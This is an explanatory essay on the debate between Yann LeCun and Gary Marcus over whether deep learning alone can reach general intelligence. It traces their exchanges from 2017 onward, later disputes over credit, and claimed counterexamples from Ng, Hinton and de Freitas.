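# Yann LeCun's reply to Gary Marcus that nobody claims deep learning alone will reach AGI

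## The dispute between Marcus and LeCun in 2017 and 2018

In January 2018 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, which argued that deep learning, the technique behind most recent progress in artificial intelligence, would need help from other techniques before machines could match people's general intelligence. Yann LeCun, a founder of deep learning and then head of AI research at Facebook, rejected the paper. Many people remember his answer as "nobody claims deep learning alone will get there". If that answer is right, Marcus had attacked a strawman, a position easier to attack than the one his opponents held.

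The sentence people remember summarizes a dispute that began politely on a stage in New York in October 2017 and flared up on Twitter in early and late 2018.

### The two men and their vocabulary

LeCun and Marcus both taught at New York University (NYU). LeCun is best known for his work in the late 1980s on convolution, a way of wiring a neural network so that it recognises an object wherever it appears in an image. He later shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with two other pioneers of deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Marcus was a professor of psychology who had studied how children learn language, and for most of his career he had argued that neural networks lack something that human minds have. He also had a machine learning company, Geometric Intelligence, which Uber bought in 2016, according to Joyner (2017), in *NYU's Gary Marcus is an Artificial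 Intelligence Contrarian*. The company itself used deep learning.

Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers by adjusting the strengths of their connections to reduce error on examples. A network takes in numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, passes them through several "hidden" layers of simple units and produces an answer. When the answer is wrong, an algorithm called back-propagation calculates how much each connection contributed to the error. Gradient descent then adjusts every connection slightly to reduce the error. After enough examples, the network has learned a mapping from inputs to outputs.

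In supervised learning, people label each example with the right answer, such as the digit shown in an image. LeCun estimated in a November 2017 lecture that this method accounted for about 95% of machine learning applications, according to notes by Vodrahalli (2017), *The Power and Limits of Deep Learning and AI*. Self-supervised learning needs no labels. The network predicts a hidden or future part of the data, such as the next frame of a film, and the actual frame serves as the right answer. In 2018 researchers usually called this unsupervised learning, an older and looser term that also covers sorting similar items into groups.

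Symbol manipulation is computing with explicit variables and rules, as algebra, logic and ordinary programs do. Anyone who hears that plonk implies queegle, and that queegle is false, can conclude that plonk is false without knowing what either word means. Marcus used this example to show why he valued symbols. The rule holds for any values, including new ones. A hybrid (or neurosymbolic) system combines neural networks with symbol manipulation. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with the breadth and flexibility of human intelligence. Definitions differ, and neither man gave a test for it that the other accepted.

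### The debate of October 2017

Marcus and LeCun debated in public at NYU on 5 October 2017, with the philosopher David Chalmers as moderator. This was three months before Marcus's paper, so nothing LeCun said that evening can be a reply to it. The debate also had a different subject. The NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness announced it, under the title *Does Artificial Intelligence Need More Innate Machinery?*, as a new round of the old argument about nature and nurture. According to the announcement, LeCun's side held that general learning mechanisms would play "the most important role" in advanced AI, and Marcus's side held that such systems would stay limited without much more built-in machinery for particular domains. The position attributed to LeCun's side leaves room for other mechanisms.

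Marcus listed ten things that he thought an AI system might need from the start. The list, printed in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (Marcus, 2018), includes representations of objects, operations over variables, causality and a capacity for weighing costs against benefits. When Chalmers pressed him, LeCun answered that none of the ten needed to be innate. Marcus expressed the disagreement as a formula, cognition = f(a, r, k, e), where a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate ways of representing things, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. He read LeCun as wanting a, r and k as close to zero as possible, leaving the rest to experience. He found it ironic that LeCun's own convolution builds one item on the list into a network, the ability to recognise an object wherever it appears.

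LeCun's answer is his strongest statement in favor of learning from this period, but it does not imply that deep learning is enough. Someone can believe that a machine should learn causality from experience and also that nobody yet has a method for making it do so.

A second list from that evening could matter more. In *Some things @GaryMarcus might say*, a post from after the release of ChatGPT, Marcus recalled that he had opened the debate with points on which he and LeCun agreed. He had emailed them to LeCun earlier that day, and LeCun had quickly accepted them. If one of the points was that deep learning does not suffice on its own, Marcus could use it to show that LeCun had conceded his thesis before the paper existed, and LeCun could use it to show that he had never held the opposite view. But Marcus posted the list as a picture and did not repeat the items in his text, so we know only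 that the two agreed on a good deal, not whether they agreed on this point. The ten items in the paper on innateness are no substitute, because LeCun rejected them.

### What Marcus argued in January 2018

Marcus posted *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* on 2 January 2018. His thesis, stated in the paper's abstract, was that "deep learning must be supplemented by other techniques" if the field is to reach AGI. He described deep learning, "as it is primarily used", as a statistical technique for classifying patterns, and raised ten concerns about it.

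1. It needs a great deal of data. A person who hears once that a "schmister" is a sister between the ages of 10 and 21 can use the word straight away, while networks work best with thousands or millions of examples.
2. What it learns is shallow and transfers badly. A system that had mastered the video game Breakout failed when researchers changed the height of the paddle or put a wall in the middle of the screen.
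3. It has no natural way to represent hierarchy, such as a clause inside a sentence.
4. It struggles with open-ended inference. "John promised Mary to leave" and "John promised to leave Mary" have different consequences, and a reader has to work them out.
5. It is opaque, which is a liability in medical diagnosis or financial trading.
6. Engineers cannot easily give it what people already know, for instance Newton's laws.
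7. It does not inherently distinguish causes from correlations. Children's vocabulary grows along with their height, but neither causes the other.
8. It presumes a stable world. The rules of Go never change, and those of politics and economics do.
9. Its answers often cannot be trusted. Networks had taken a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle.
10. It is hard to engineer with, because good results under one set of conditions give no guarantee under another.

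Nine of the ten headings contain the words "thus far". The list describes the methods of 2017 and is not meant as a proof about what neural networks can ever do.

Marcus traced many of these problems to the difficulty of generalising beyond the training examples, which he illustrated with an experiment from 1997. He trained small networks on the identity function, f(x) = x, which returns its input unchanged, using only even numbers. The networks received numbers in binary, with one input unit for each of the values 8, 4, 2 and 1, and had to switch on the matching output units. After training, they handled other even numbers correctly but failed on every odd one. Even numbers never use the unit for 1, so the correct setting of that output had been "off" throughout training. Given 15, a network therefore copied the 8, the 4 and the 2 but left out the 1, and answered 14.

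Adding hidden units or layers did not help. One can object that the network's choice was not strictly an error, because the examples fit two rules equally well, "copy the number" and "copy all of it except the last digit". Marcus's complaint was that people easily carry a pattern over to new cases and these networks did not. He cited newer work as evidence that modern systems still had this weakness. Robin Jia and Percy Liang, for example, had added a distracting sentence to the passages in a reading test, and the average accuracy of sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%. Such results show that the networks of the day were brittle. Marcus himself inferred from this that "we need to look to different kinds of solutions", and that inference is the main point in dispute.

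Marcus wanted to supplement deep learning, not abandon it. He called it a power screwdriver in a world that also needs hammers and wrenches, and suggested four places to look for other tools: unsupervised learning, symbol manipulation within hybrid systems, the psychology of human thinking, and harder tests. He had been blunter a few months earlier, when he tweeted on 15 September 2017, "Deep Learning is not enough, and we need to start over". The Next Web's *That's not how any of this works* (2018) reprinted the tweet. A reader who knew it could understandably miss that the paper was more moderate.

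Marcus wrote that deep learning cannot be considered a general solution to AI, "as it sometimes is in the popular press", and cited a *New York Times Magazine* article with the phrase "poised to reinvent computing itself". The only expert he named as promising too much was Andrew Ng, a former head of AI teams at Google and Baidu, who had written in 2016 that AI could probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second. Marcus quoted no researcher as saying that deep learning alone would produce AGI, and he cited leading researchers in support of his position. He noted that Hinton had told a reporter he was "deeply suspicious" of back-propagation, and that Hinton and LeCun had both recently named unsupervised learning as a way past data-hungry supervised methods. His paper therefore partly made the point later used in reply to him, that the field's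 leaders already had doubts.

### The replies of January 2018

The first prominent rebuttal came from Thomas Dietterich, a senior machine learning researcher, in a series of at least ten tweets. He called the paper a "disappointing article" that barely touched on achievements such as machine translation. According to Synced's *Gary Marcus' Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018), he also made two technical points. He argued first that deep learning learns representations as well as mappings. A translation network, he said, reads the source sentence, represents it in memory and then generates a new sentence, and it does so better than any symbolic system had. He also described deep learning as "essentially a new style of programming", in which researchers assemble reusable parts such as convolution and memory units and train the whole by gradient methods.

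That second point reflects a disagreement about what counts as deep learning. Marcus had cited some of the same kind of work, networks with an external memory or with built-in program instructions, as first steps towards hybrids. He also counted DeepMind's Go programs, AlphaGo and its successors, as hybrids because their programmers had built in tree search, a classical procedure for exploring moves and countermoves. One side could therefore see a new system as progress within deep learning while the other saw it as proof that deep learning needed supplementing.

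LeCun endorsed Dietterich's tweets, writing "Tom is exactly right." He also dismissed the paper as "mostly wrong", according to Marcus, who was still aggrieved when he quoted the phrase again four years later in *How New are Yann LeCun's "New" Ideas?* (Marcus, 2022). Then, in an exchange with Marcus and the journalist Jason Pontin, LeCun suggested that Marcus might have confused deep learning with supervised learning, and said the number of valuable recommendations Marcus had made was "exactly zero".

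The paper contradicts the charge of confusion. Marcus wrote there that deep learning and unsupervised learning "are not in logical opposition", and he described LeCun's own idea of training a network to predict the next frame of a film. He thought the idea useful but expected it to leave most of his ten concerns unresolved, since such a system would still need masses of data and would still lack explicit variables. The charge does have some basis, because Marcus had excluded uses of deep learning beyond classification from the scope of his article, and much of his evidence came from networks trained on labelled examples. If LeCun expected the next advances to come from elsewhere, he could fairly say that the evidence did not apply to them. The verdict of "exactly zero" is harder to defend, because unsupervised learning was the first of Marcus's four recommendations and LeCun was one of its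 best-known advocates.

### The second round, in November 2018

The dispute resumed when Bengio told *Technology Review* that he wanted to build on deep learning and extend it to reasoning, causality and exploring the world. Marcus tweeted the passage and added that it was "not unlike" what he had been saying since 2012. Several researchers thought he was claiming credit for something the field already knew. LeCun challenged Marcus to stop "making a career of criticizing it without proposing practical alternatives". He then conceded that a critic need not offer alternatives, but insisted that credit for a solution belongs to someone who has proposed one.

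In Nautilus' *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (2018), published on 5 December, Marcus complained that LeCun had falsely said he hated deep learning. Marcus said he hated the notion that deep learning "might, all by itself, get us to general intelligence", given a little more time and data, and again offered Ng's sentence as his example. He repeated the complaint early the next year in Synced's *AI Hasn't Found Its Isaac Newton* (2019), saying that LeCun had him calling deep learning terrible, when his position was that "it's not sufficient in itself". By then Marcus was accusing LeCun of misrepresenting his position, the same accusation that people remember LeCun making against him.

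LeCun made his most considered statement in a tweet of 26 November, which The Next Web reproduced in *World renowned AI experts duke it out on Twitter* (2018). He wrote that since deep learning existed and AGI did not, "it's quite obvious to everyone that we are missing something", and that the interesting question was what was missing. He expected deep learning, which he defined as "gradient-based learning of non-linear functions", to be part of the solution.

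In another 2018 exchange, Marcus urged people to "stop pretending" that object recognition was solved. He had a real weakness in mind. His *Nautilus* essay described an experiment in which Michael Alcorn, Anh Nguyen and colleagues rotated familiar objects into unusual positions and got a standard network to label an overturned school bus as a snowplow. But his tweet did not name anyone who was pretending. One critic, who was not LeCun, answered that nobody was, and asked, "Name me one researcher who is pretending?" LeCun replied sarcastically that Facebook obviously had a huge team "pretending" to work on image recognition, and that 6,500 people had "pretended" to attend that year's main computer vision conference.

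### Did LeCun say it?

LeCun is not known to have said "nobody claims deep learning alone will get there" in any tweet, interview or lecture. The sentence paraphrases more than one person. The tweet of 26 November, which appeals to what is "obvious to everyone", is the closest to it. The same month, *Wired* quoted him as having made many of the critics' points "over and over again for the past four years", in a passage reposted by pbokelly (2018) in *How to Teach Artificial Intelligence Some Common Sense*. The demand for a name came from the other critic in the exchange about object recognition. The first person to apply the thought to general AI may have been a journalist, who wrote in The Next Web that January that no one appeared to be promoting deep learning as the road to it. The word "alone" is closer to Marcus's vocabulary than to LeCun's, and Marcus later used it in a title, *Deep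 Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*.

LeCun did make a claim of this type in a 2022 essay with the philosopher Jacob Browning, which Marcus quoted indignantly. They wrote that "everyone working in" deep learning agrees that human-like AI requires symbol manipulation. That claim is different from, and bolder than, anything in LeCun's 2018 tweets.

The paraphrase is a reasonable summary of LeCun's attitude, but his actual words show that "deep learning alone" is ambiguous. When he accused Marcus of mixing up deep learning and supervised learning, the position that nobody held was the supervised reading, that labelled examples would be enough. Marcus's phrase about a little more time and a little more data suggests a scaling reading, that the methods of the day would reach AGI with more parameters, data and computing power but no new ideas. LeCun's definition of November 2018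 is much wider than either. If deep learning is any gradient-based learning of non-linear functions, then "deep learning alone" includes designs that nobody had yet invented, provided that they contain no built-in symbol manipulation. On this broad reading, LeCun's "missing something" could turn out to be more deep learning, and it is far less obvious that nobody believed deep learning alone would reach AGI.

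## LeCun's case that the field already knew the limits

LeCun can defend his reply by showing that he and his colleagues called their own methods insufficient without any prompting from Marcus. There are many such statements, but how far they support him depends on whether he is rejecting the supervised, the scaling or the broad reading of "deep learning alone". His position is roughly that a gradient-trained network of some new design will be enough, which is consistent with denying that labelled examples or larger models will be.

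### Labelled examples

LeCun early and repeatedly rejected the idea that supervised deep learning would be enough to reach AGI. In an interview with *IEEE Spectrum*, part of which a blog reposted as *What can a Deep Learning system do that other machine learning systems* (2015), he called the type of learning then in use "very restricted". He said that a network needs people to label millions of pictures, while a baby works out for itself that an object hidden behind another one still exists. He concluded that artificial systems "are missing some very basic principles of biological learning".

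LeCun also explained why the field relied on labelled data even though its leaders doubted supervised learning. He, Hinton, Bengio and Ng had helped revive deep learning in the mid-2000s with the idea of using mostly unsupervised learning. But anyone could beat the unsupervised techniques by collecting more labelled data, so industry used supervised learning for everything.

LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) made the same forecast in a review of deep learning for *Nature* that May, writing that they expected unsupervised learning to become "far more important in the longer term". In September 2016 LeCun told a conference that current models could recognise the world but had trouble reasoning and planning, according to The Register's *Facebook's AI boss is on a mission to end spoon-fed machine intelligence* (2016).

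His main argument concerned how much a machine can learn from each example. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton quantified this in *Deep Learning for AI*, the Turing lecture they published in 2021. A label that picks one of N categories conveys at most log₂(N) bits of information, so a choice among 1,000 kinds of object conveys about 10 bits. A video contains millions of bits, and a machine that tries to predict the next frame can learn from all of them. In slides for a lecture at Cargèse in Corsica on 27 August 2018, LeCun illustrated this with a cake in which self-supervised learning was the sponge, supervised learning the icing and reinforcement learning the cherry. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from occasional rewards, and the best such method on his chart needed 83 hours of play to reach human level on a typical Atari game.

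The slides also included the slogan "The revolution will not be supervised", with "nor purely reinforced" in brackets. LeCun also used the slogan in a talk at NYU, where he said of existing AI systems that "none of them is real AI", according to NYU Tandon's *"The Revolution Will Not be Supervised" Promises Facebook's Yann LeCun*.

For almost three years before Marcus's paper appeared, LeCun had publicly rejected the claim that supervised deep learning alone would reach AGI. This does little to weaken Marcus's argument, because he considered unsupervised learning in the paper and expected it to fall short too.

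### Larger models

In his Facebook post *Differentiable Programming* of 5 January 2018, three days after Marcus posted his paper, LeCun proposed that title as a new name for deep learning. The name suits the new style of programming that Dietterich also described, in which a programmer writes only the outline, including loops and conditions, and the network learns the exact operations from examples. LeCun admitted that the term was "little more than a rebranding" and added that "this won't be sufficient to take us to 'true' AI". He said other concepts would be necessary, such as predictive learning, which he had now decided to call "Imputative Learning".

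The best single piece of evidence for LeCun's reply is a post he wrote that week celebrating his field, in which he said plainly that the deep learning of the day would not reach AGI. The post does not mention Marcus, so it is unclear whether LeCun had him in mind.

LeCun made the point repeatedly that year. He titled a June talk to the Industrial Research Institute *The Power and Limits Of Deep Learning* (2018), and in the Cargèse slides he listed AGI among the things that "we cannot have (yet)", along with household robots and machines with common sense.

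By 2021 the idea that scaling alone could reach AGI had become a serious proposal. GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, wrote noticeably better text than its predecessor, which had 1.5 billion. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged this and expected scaling to improve existing systems a lot, but they also saw "fundamental deficiencies of current deep learning that cannot be overcome by scaling alone". They wrote that current systems needed too many labels or trials, coped badly when conditions differed from those in training, and had barely started on tasks that take a deliberate sequence of steps. Marcus's 2018 list includes problems similar to all three.

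Bengio and Hinton had also discussed such limits in their own talks. TechTalks' *The case for hybrid artificial intelligence* (2020) mentions a 2019 talk in which Bengio called for networks that could handle causes and new combinations of familiar parts, and a 2020 talk in which Hinton described the shortcomings of convolutional networks.

The statements of three men cannot show that nobody believed in scaling, and LeCun now says that many people do. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, he said that "a lot of people in AI" think they already have the right paradigm and "we just need to scale it up", and added, "I famously don't believe this." On the scaling reading, then, LeCun could still argue in 2026 that nobody had made the claim in 2018, but not that nobody makes it now.

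### New kinds of deep learning

LeCun's warnings usually come with a qualifier such as "current" or "yet", and he wanted to add more machinery that learns. In *L'apprentissage Profond*, his inaugural lecture at the Collège de France, LeCun (2016) summed up deep learning as "The Entire Machine is Trainable". On 13 July 2021 he tweeted that AI needed new learning paradigms, since nobody could explain how people learn to drive with 20 hours of practice. But he had "no doubt" that these paradigms would apply "some sort of gradient-based optimization" to complex networks, which he said was also known as deep learning. His "Imputative Learning" also keeps the gradient method but changes what a network has to predict.

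The closing passage of the 2015 *Nature* review contains the same combination. LeCun and colleagues wrote that major progress would come from "systems that combine representation learning with complex reasoning". Representation learning means that a network finds useful features in the data by itself, so this reads like a concession that such learning is not enough on its own. But for the reasoning, they called for new paradigms that would replace "rule-based manipulation of symbolic expressions" with "operations on large vectors".

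The three men preferred vectors, which are lists of numbers, to symbols because vectors can represent similarity. In a logic program, the symbols for Tuesday and Thursday have nothing in common unless someone writes a rule that connects them. A network can learn similar vectors for the two days, so much of what it learns about one carries over to the other. The review gave early examples of networks doing work that would normally require symbol manipulation. One had learned to sort a list, and another, given a 15-sentence version of *The Lord of the Rings*, correctly answered the question "where is Frodo now?"

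In 2021 Bengio and colleagues listed the abilities that symbolic AI had aimed for, including reasoning and the use of abstract variables, and wrote, "We would like to design neural networks which can do all these things". The networks would still work with vectors. TechTalks' *The future of deep learning, according to its pioneers* (2021) reported this as a belief that better architectures would one day reproduce the intelligence of people and animals in full, with symbol manipulation and common sense as part of it. That belief almost exactly matches the broad reading, but the journalist had turned the three researchers' wish into a forecast.

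On this reading, LeCun's retort does not describe his own position well, because nearly everything he proposed to add in these years falls within his own wide definition of deep learning. Still, he never promised that networks trained by gradient methods would be enough, and in November 2018 he said only that deep learning would be part of the solution.

### The *Noema* exchange of 2022

The closest documented version of the reply dates from June 2022, when Browning and LeCun wrote in *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence* that everyone in deep learning agrees symbol manipulation is "a necessary feature for creating human-like AI". They also wrote that "you can't build human-like intelligence just by scaling up".

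They thought the real question was whether engineers must build symbol manipulation into a machine or whether the machine can learn it. They objected to building it in partly because a module that applies strict rules to discrete symbols does not respond smoothly to the small adjustments that gradient descent makes, so gradient descent cannot train a system through such a module. They also feared that the module would force all reasoning through a bottleneck. Their alternative was to train a network on examples of people using symbols, much as children learn long multiplication at school.

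Browning and LeCun conceded that the networks of 2022 did this unreliably. The image generator DALL-E could produce a Roman sculpture of a bearded philosopher in a tropical shirt, but when they asked for a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel, it sometimes drew a pink beagle or put the harness on the squirrel. They considered the problem surmountable. Critics had earlier claimed that networks could not compute non-linear functions, were too hard to train and needed too much labeled data, and researchers had got past each problem.

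Marcus replied in *Noema* that the two were "walking back decades of history", and he quoted the second half of the *Nature* passage as proof. He also quoted Christopher Manning, a Stanford professor of AI, who sensed "some evolution" in LeCun's position and asked of the sentence about everyone in deep learning, "Was that really true a decade ago, or is it even true now?!?" Marcus denied that he had ever ruled out learning symbol manipulation. In his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, he had called it unlikely, but not impossible, that people learn it from scratch. He argued that "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid", because how a system acquires an ability is a separate question from how the system works afterwards.

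Whether LeCun reversed himself depends on whether "symbol manipulation" refers to an ability or to a mechanism. Browning and LeCun wrote that deep learning aims at the right kind of symbol-using behaviour, not at "symbol manipulation inside the machine". If they meant the behaviour, their sentence about everyone agreeing is consistent with the 2015 review, which also favoured the ability and rejected the mechanism. The sentence is then close to trivial, because nobody would call a machine human-like if it could not learn algebra. If they meant the mechanism, the sentence contradicts the review and Manning's doubt is justified. The first interpretation fits the rest of the essay better, so "walking back" is too strong. Still, someone who read only that sentence would not learn that the field had argued about symbols for decades.

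The same essay contains evidence against the retort on the broad reading. Browning and LeCun reported that many researchers "are convinced" that deep learning already reasons with symbols and will keep getting better at it. These researchers may expect to need new architectures, but they do not expect to need anything from outside deep learning.

Marcus's terms are as loose as LeCun's. He counted a network that had learned to manipulate symbols as a hybrid, and argued that any new idea that made such learning possible would be innate "by definition", because programmers would have to build it into the software. If someone trained such a network, LeCun could call it deep learning, Marcus could call it a hybrid, and both could claim to have been right.

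### The dispute over credit

In September 2022 LeCun told ZDNet that current deep learning methods were "necessary but not sufficient". Marcus responded with seven pairs of quotations that set LeCun's recent remarks beside his own earlier ones, mostly from the 2018 paper. In one pair both men compare deep learning to a ladder that will not reach the moon, a comparison Marcus had made in *The New Yorker* in 2012. He declined to accuse LeCun of plagiarism and supposed that LeCun had "probably reached these conclusions honestly". But by November 2025, after an admiring profile of LeCun in *The Wall Street Journal*, Marcus was accusing him of "plagiarism of ideas" over convolutional networks, language models, scaling, common sense and world models.

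The dates do not support the main accusation of 2022, that LeCun copied Marcus. LeCun had written that deep learning "won't be sufficient" in the same week that Marcus's paper appeared, and had said much the same in 2015. Marcus had written even earlier, in 2012, that deep learning was "only part of the larger challenge of building intelligent machines", but saying it first does not show that LeCun copied him. The ladder metaphor is also weak evidence, because Marcus himself introduced it in 2012 as a paraphrase of "an old parable".

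Several of Marcus's charges from 2025 are no stronger. He wrote that for years LeCun hardly seemed to emphasise common sense, but it was the stated goal of the research LeCun described in September 2016. Marcus thought he was probably the first to doubt pure scaling in public, in 2022, but LeCun had signed the Turing lecture a year earlier. Marcus had himself expressed that doubt earlier still, in February 2020, when he compared waiting for reasoning to emerge from ever larger bodies of text to "waiting for a miracle". The Cargèse slides of 2018 include a diagram of an agent that simulates the world before it acts, while Marcus dates his own campaign for world models to 2019. Jürgen Schmidhuber, another pioneer of neural networks, had advocated adding world models to networks since 1990, so he has a better claim to neglected credit than Marcus does.

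Marcus has a stronger case on language models. When he began criticising GPT-2 in 2019, LeCun accused him of fighting a rearguard action. In November 2022 LeCun was still promoting his own company's language models as "amazing work". According to Marcus, LeCun changed his mind only weeks later, when ChatGPT overshadowed them. That date is somewhat too late, because Marcus's own post of September 2022 quotes an essay in which LeCun and Browning had written that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence". Even so, Marcus had made the criticism about three years before that.

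Marcus can also fairly complain of discourtesy. The 2021 Turing lecture covers much of the same ground as his 2018 paper, but none of its 87 references is to his work. LeCun also falsely told ZDNet that Marcus had never written a peer-reviewed paper on AI, and ZDNet published a correction.

### AMI Labs and world models

LeCun has since started a company based on his view of what is missing. He told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta, and raised a reported $1 billion for the new company, according to Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. He is executive chairman of the company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. At a conference in Paris in July 2026, he argued that large language models are useful but a dead end on the way to real intelligence.

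LeCun wants to build world models instead. A world model takes the current state of the world and a possible action, and predicts the state that follows. A machine with such a model can plan by trying out sequences of actions in the model, comparing the results with a goal and choosing the best sequence, even in a situation that is new to it. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun said that a pure language model cannot do this, because it produces one word after another without searching for a good answer. He acknowledged that some newer systems generate many candidate answers and pick the best, but called this a very primitive form of search.

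The hard part is learning a world model from video. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next word because the number of words is finite. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame, and most of the detail in a frame is unpredictable. LeCun's proposed solution is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder network turns the input into an abstract representation that leaves out the unpredictable details, and a second network makes predictions within that representation. He compared this to the discovery that the Earth orbits the Sun, which made the seemingly backward motion of some planets easy to explain. The two networks have to learn together, so training can settle on a useless solution in which the encoder ignores its input and always produces the same output, which the second network then predicts perfectly.

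LeCun thinks that AI still needs "a few conceptual breakthroughs". JEPA, his main candidate for one, consists of neural networks that learn from unlabelled data, so it is deep learning by his definition. He also wants AI to search for a good plan, an older idea that he credits to classical AI. Marcus had called DeepMind's Go programs hybrids partly because they use tree search, and he could say the same of a planner at AMI Labs. But LeCun wants the search to run over continuous representations, not words or other symbols.

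## Marcus's counterexamples and how well they hold

Marcus also complained that his position had been turned into a strawman. He told Synced in early 2019 that he had never called deep learning terrible, only insufficient by itself. He thought it was good at classifying images and labelling parts of speech but bad at understanding a scene or the meaning of a sentence, and that it was misleading to say anyone could "build a whole house with that one tool".

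Marcus had more reason to complain in 2022, when Browning and LeCun wrote that he thought deep learning could make no further progress. He replied that he expected progress, but thought deep learning alone was the wrong tool for reasoning and for combining familiar parts into new meanings. That June, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that Marcus thought the failures of GPT models "prove" that purely statistical AI is a dead end. Marcus replied in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* that he had called such failures evidence, never proof.

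These complaints are mostly fair, because only Marcus's tweets, not the 2018 paper, support the harsher version. But if he objects only to the idea that deep learning is enough, he has to show that someone holds it. He told Synced that people had found a method that works on certain problems and "assume that it will work for all problems", but he didn't name anyone.

### What a counterexample has to show

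LeCun said that nobody claims deep learning alone will reach AGI, so one person who did is enough to refute him. Four questions help decide whether a quotation is such a counterexample. Is the speaker a deep learning researcher? Does the claim cover general intelligence? Does it exclude other techniques, and if so, on which reading (supervised, scaling or broad)? Did the speaker make it before LeCun's replies of January and November 2018?

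The third question is the hardest to answer. When Alexander offered a bet on whether a "deep learning based model" would reach AGI, Marcus objected that the phrase was too vague. It could describe a hybrid in which deep learning was one of a dozen mechanisms, so both sides could claim to have won. The quotations below are vague in the same way.

### Andrew Ng's one-second rule

Andrew Ng, whom Marcus accused in his 2018 paper of promising too much, was certainly a deep learning researcher, and he wrote early enough, in November 2016. In *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now*, Ng (2016) gave executives the rule of thumb that AI could probably soon take over mental tasks that take a person less than a second. His examples included spotting suspicious behaviour in security video, judging whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian, and finding abusive posts.

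The rule does not cover general intelligence, as Ng made clear in the same article. He wrote that almost all recent progress came from supervised learning, in which software takes an input A and quickly produces a simple response B. Human intelligence "also does much more than A→B", he added, and though a breakthrough might make higher levels of intelligence possible, there was "still no clear path yet to this goal". He also called the need for huge amounts of data the method's "Achilles' heel", and this need is the first of Marcus's ten concerns.

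Ng warned that quick tasks often belong to a larger process, and that working out how they connect to the rest of it matters too. He did not extend his rule to longer thinking. Someone else could argue that if longer thinking is a chain of one-second steps, a machine that can do every step might be able to do all of it.

Ng repeated the rule in a 2017 talk at MIT, *The State of Artificial Intelligence*, this time applying it to "anything" a typical person can do in under a second. But while he was at Baidu, he told a Stanford audience that AI was "still extremely limited today relative to what human intelligence is", according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business's *Andrew Ng*.

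In his 2018 paper, Marcus treated Ng's rule as hype that could disappoint investors and bring on another "AI winter", like the slump of the 1970s. That criticism is reasonable, because people understand a sentence in under a second and the machines of 2018 could not do so reliably. In an essay that December, he also cited the rule as an example of the belief that deep learning might reach general intelligence by itself. It is a poor example, because Ng had expressly not claimed that. By 2022, Marcus was listing Ng among the deep learning leaders who had signalled support for hybrid systems.

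### Geoffrey Hinton: "able to do everything"

Geoffrey Hinton is a much better example. In an October 2020 interview, MIT Technology Review's *Deep learning is going to be able to do everything*, a journalist suggested to him that he thought deep learning "will be enough to replicate all of human intelligence" and asked what made him so sure. Hinton did not correct her. He replied with the sentence that became the headline, and immediately added that "quite a few conceptual breakthroughs" would have to come first. When she asked whether deep learning could approximate all human intelligence after those breakthroughs, he said yes.

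His example of a breakthrough was the transformer, a 2017 network design that produces very good vectors for word meanings. He wanted "a bunch more breakthroughs like that", particularly ones that would let large vectors of neural activity carry out reasoning. He also wanted far more scale. He put the human brain at about 100 trillion connections and GPT-3 at 175 billion, which makes the brain nearly 600 times larger, though he rounded this up to a thousand.

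Hinton therefore rejected the scaling reading, since he thought new ideas were necessary as well as size. On the broad reading he is a clear counterexample. Transformers learn by gradient methods, so breakthroughs "like that" would be more deep learning, and he did not expect to need symbols inside the machine. He illustrated this with an old dispute in cognitive science over whether people who picture something in their minds are manipulating an array of pixels or a symbolic description. Hinton thought both sides wrongly assumed that the inside of the head resembles the pictures and symbols outside it. He guessed that symbols "just exist out there in the external world", though he called the symbolic approach "a perfectly reasonable thing to try".

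When Marcus quoted the interview in *Noema* in 2022, he left out the breakthroughs Hinton had described, as the interview's headline had. The omission barely weakens Marcus's argument there that Hinton was hostile to symbols, because none of the breakthroughs involved them. But it would mislead anyone who took the quotation as proof that Hinton believed in scaling alone.

The interview came almost two years after LeCun's last 2018 reply, so Hinton's earlier views matter. He had long dismissed symbols. According to Marcus, he gave a talk at Stanford in 2015 called "Aetherial Symbols", after the aether that physicists once wrongly believed carried light. Around 2018 he compared work on symbols to wasting time on gasoline engines when electric ones were obviously better.

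But the broad reading combines contempt for symbols with confidence that networks trained by gradient methods will be enough, and in 2017 Hinton seemed to lack that confidence. The 2018 paper quotes the news site Axios's paraphrase of his suggestion that "entirely new methods will probably have to be invented". He was worried about back-propagation, the algorithm that calculates the gradients, so the new methods might have fallen outside even LeCun's wide definition of deep learning. Synced reported that Hinton, LeCun and Bengio agreed at a conference in Montreal that October that deep learning research was no longer on the fast track. Marcus praised Hinton's doubts as courageous, so he could hardly also cite the Hinton of 2017 as someone who thought the existing method was enough.

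Bengio may be a second counterexample on the broad reading. Marcus wrote that in their December 2019 debate, Bengio "explicitly denied the need for symbol manipulation". That debate also took place after 2018, and someone who denies the need for symbols could still think deep learning lacks something else.

### Nando de Freitas: "The Game is Over!"

Nando de Freitas, a senior researcher at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, made the boldest claim about scaling. In May 2022 DeepMind presented Gato, a single model that could do 604 tasks, such as playing Atari games, captioning images and stacking blocks with a robot arm. MIT Technology Review's *The Hype Around DeepMind’s New AI Model* (2022) noted that de Freitas was one of its creators. A journalist at The Next Web was unimpressed and compared Gato to a games console that stores 600 games. On 14 May de Freitas replied on Twitter, "It's all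 about scale now! The Game is Over!"

The Next Web's *DeepMind researcher claims new Gato AI could lead to AGI* printed de Freitas's whole thread, which is more specific than the slogan. He wanted models that were bigger, safer and more efficient, with "smarter memory", more kinds of input and "INNOVATIVE DATA". He wrote that solving "these scaling challenges is what will deliver AGI". He said this required research, such as S4, a network design for handling very long sequences. "Philosophy about symbols" was not needed, he said, because big networks "have no issue creating them and manipulating them".

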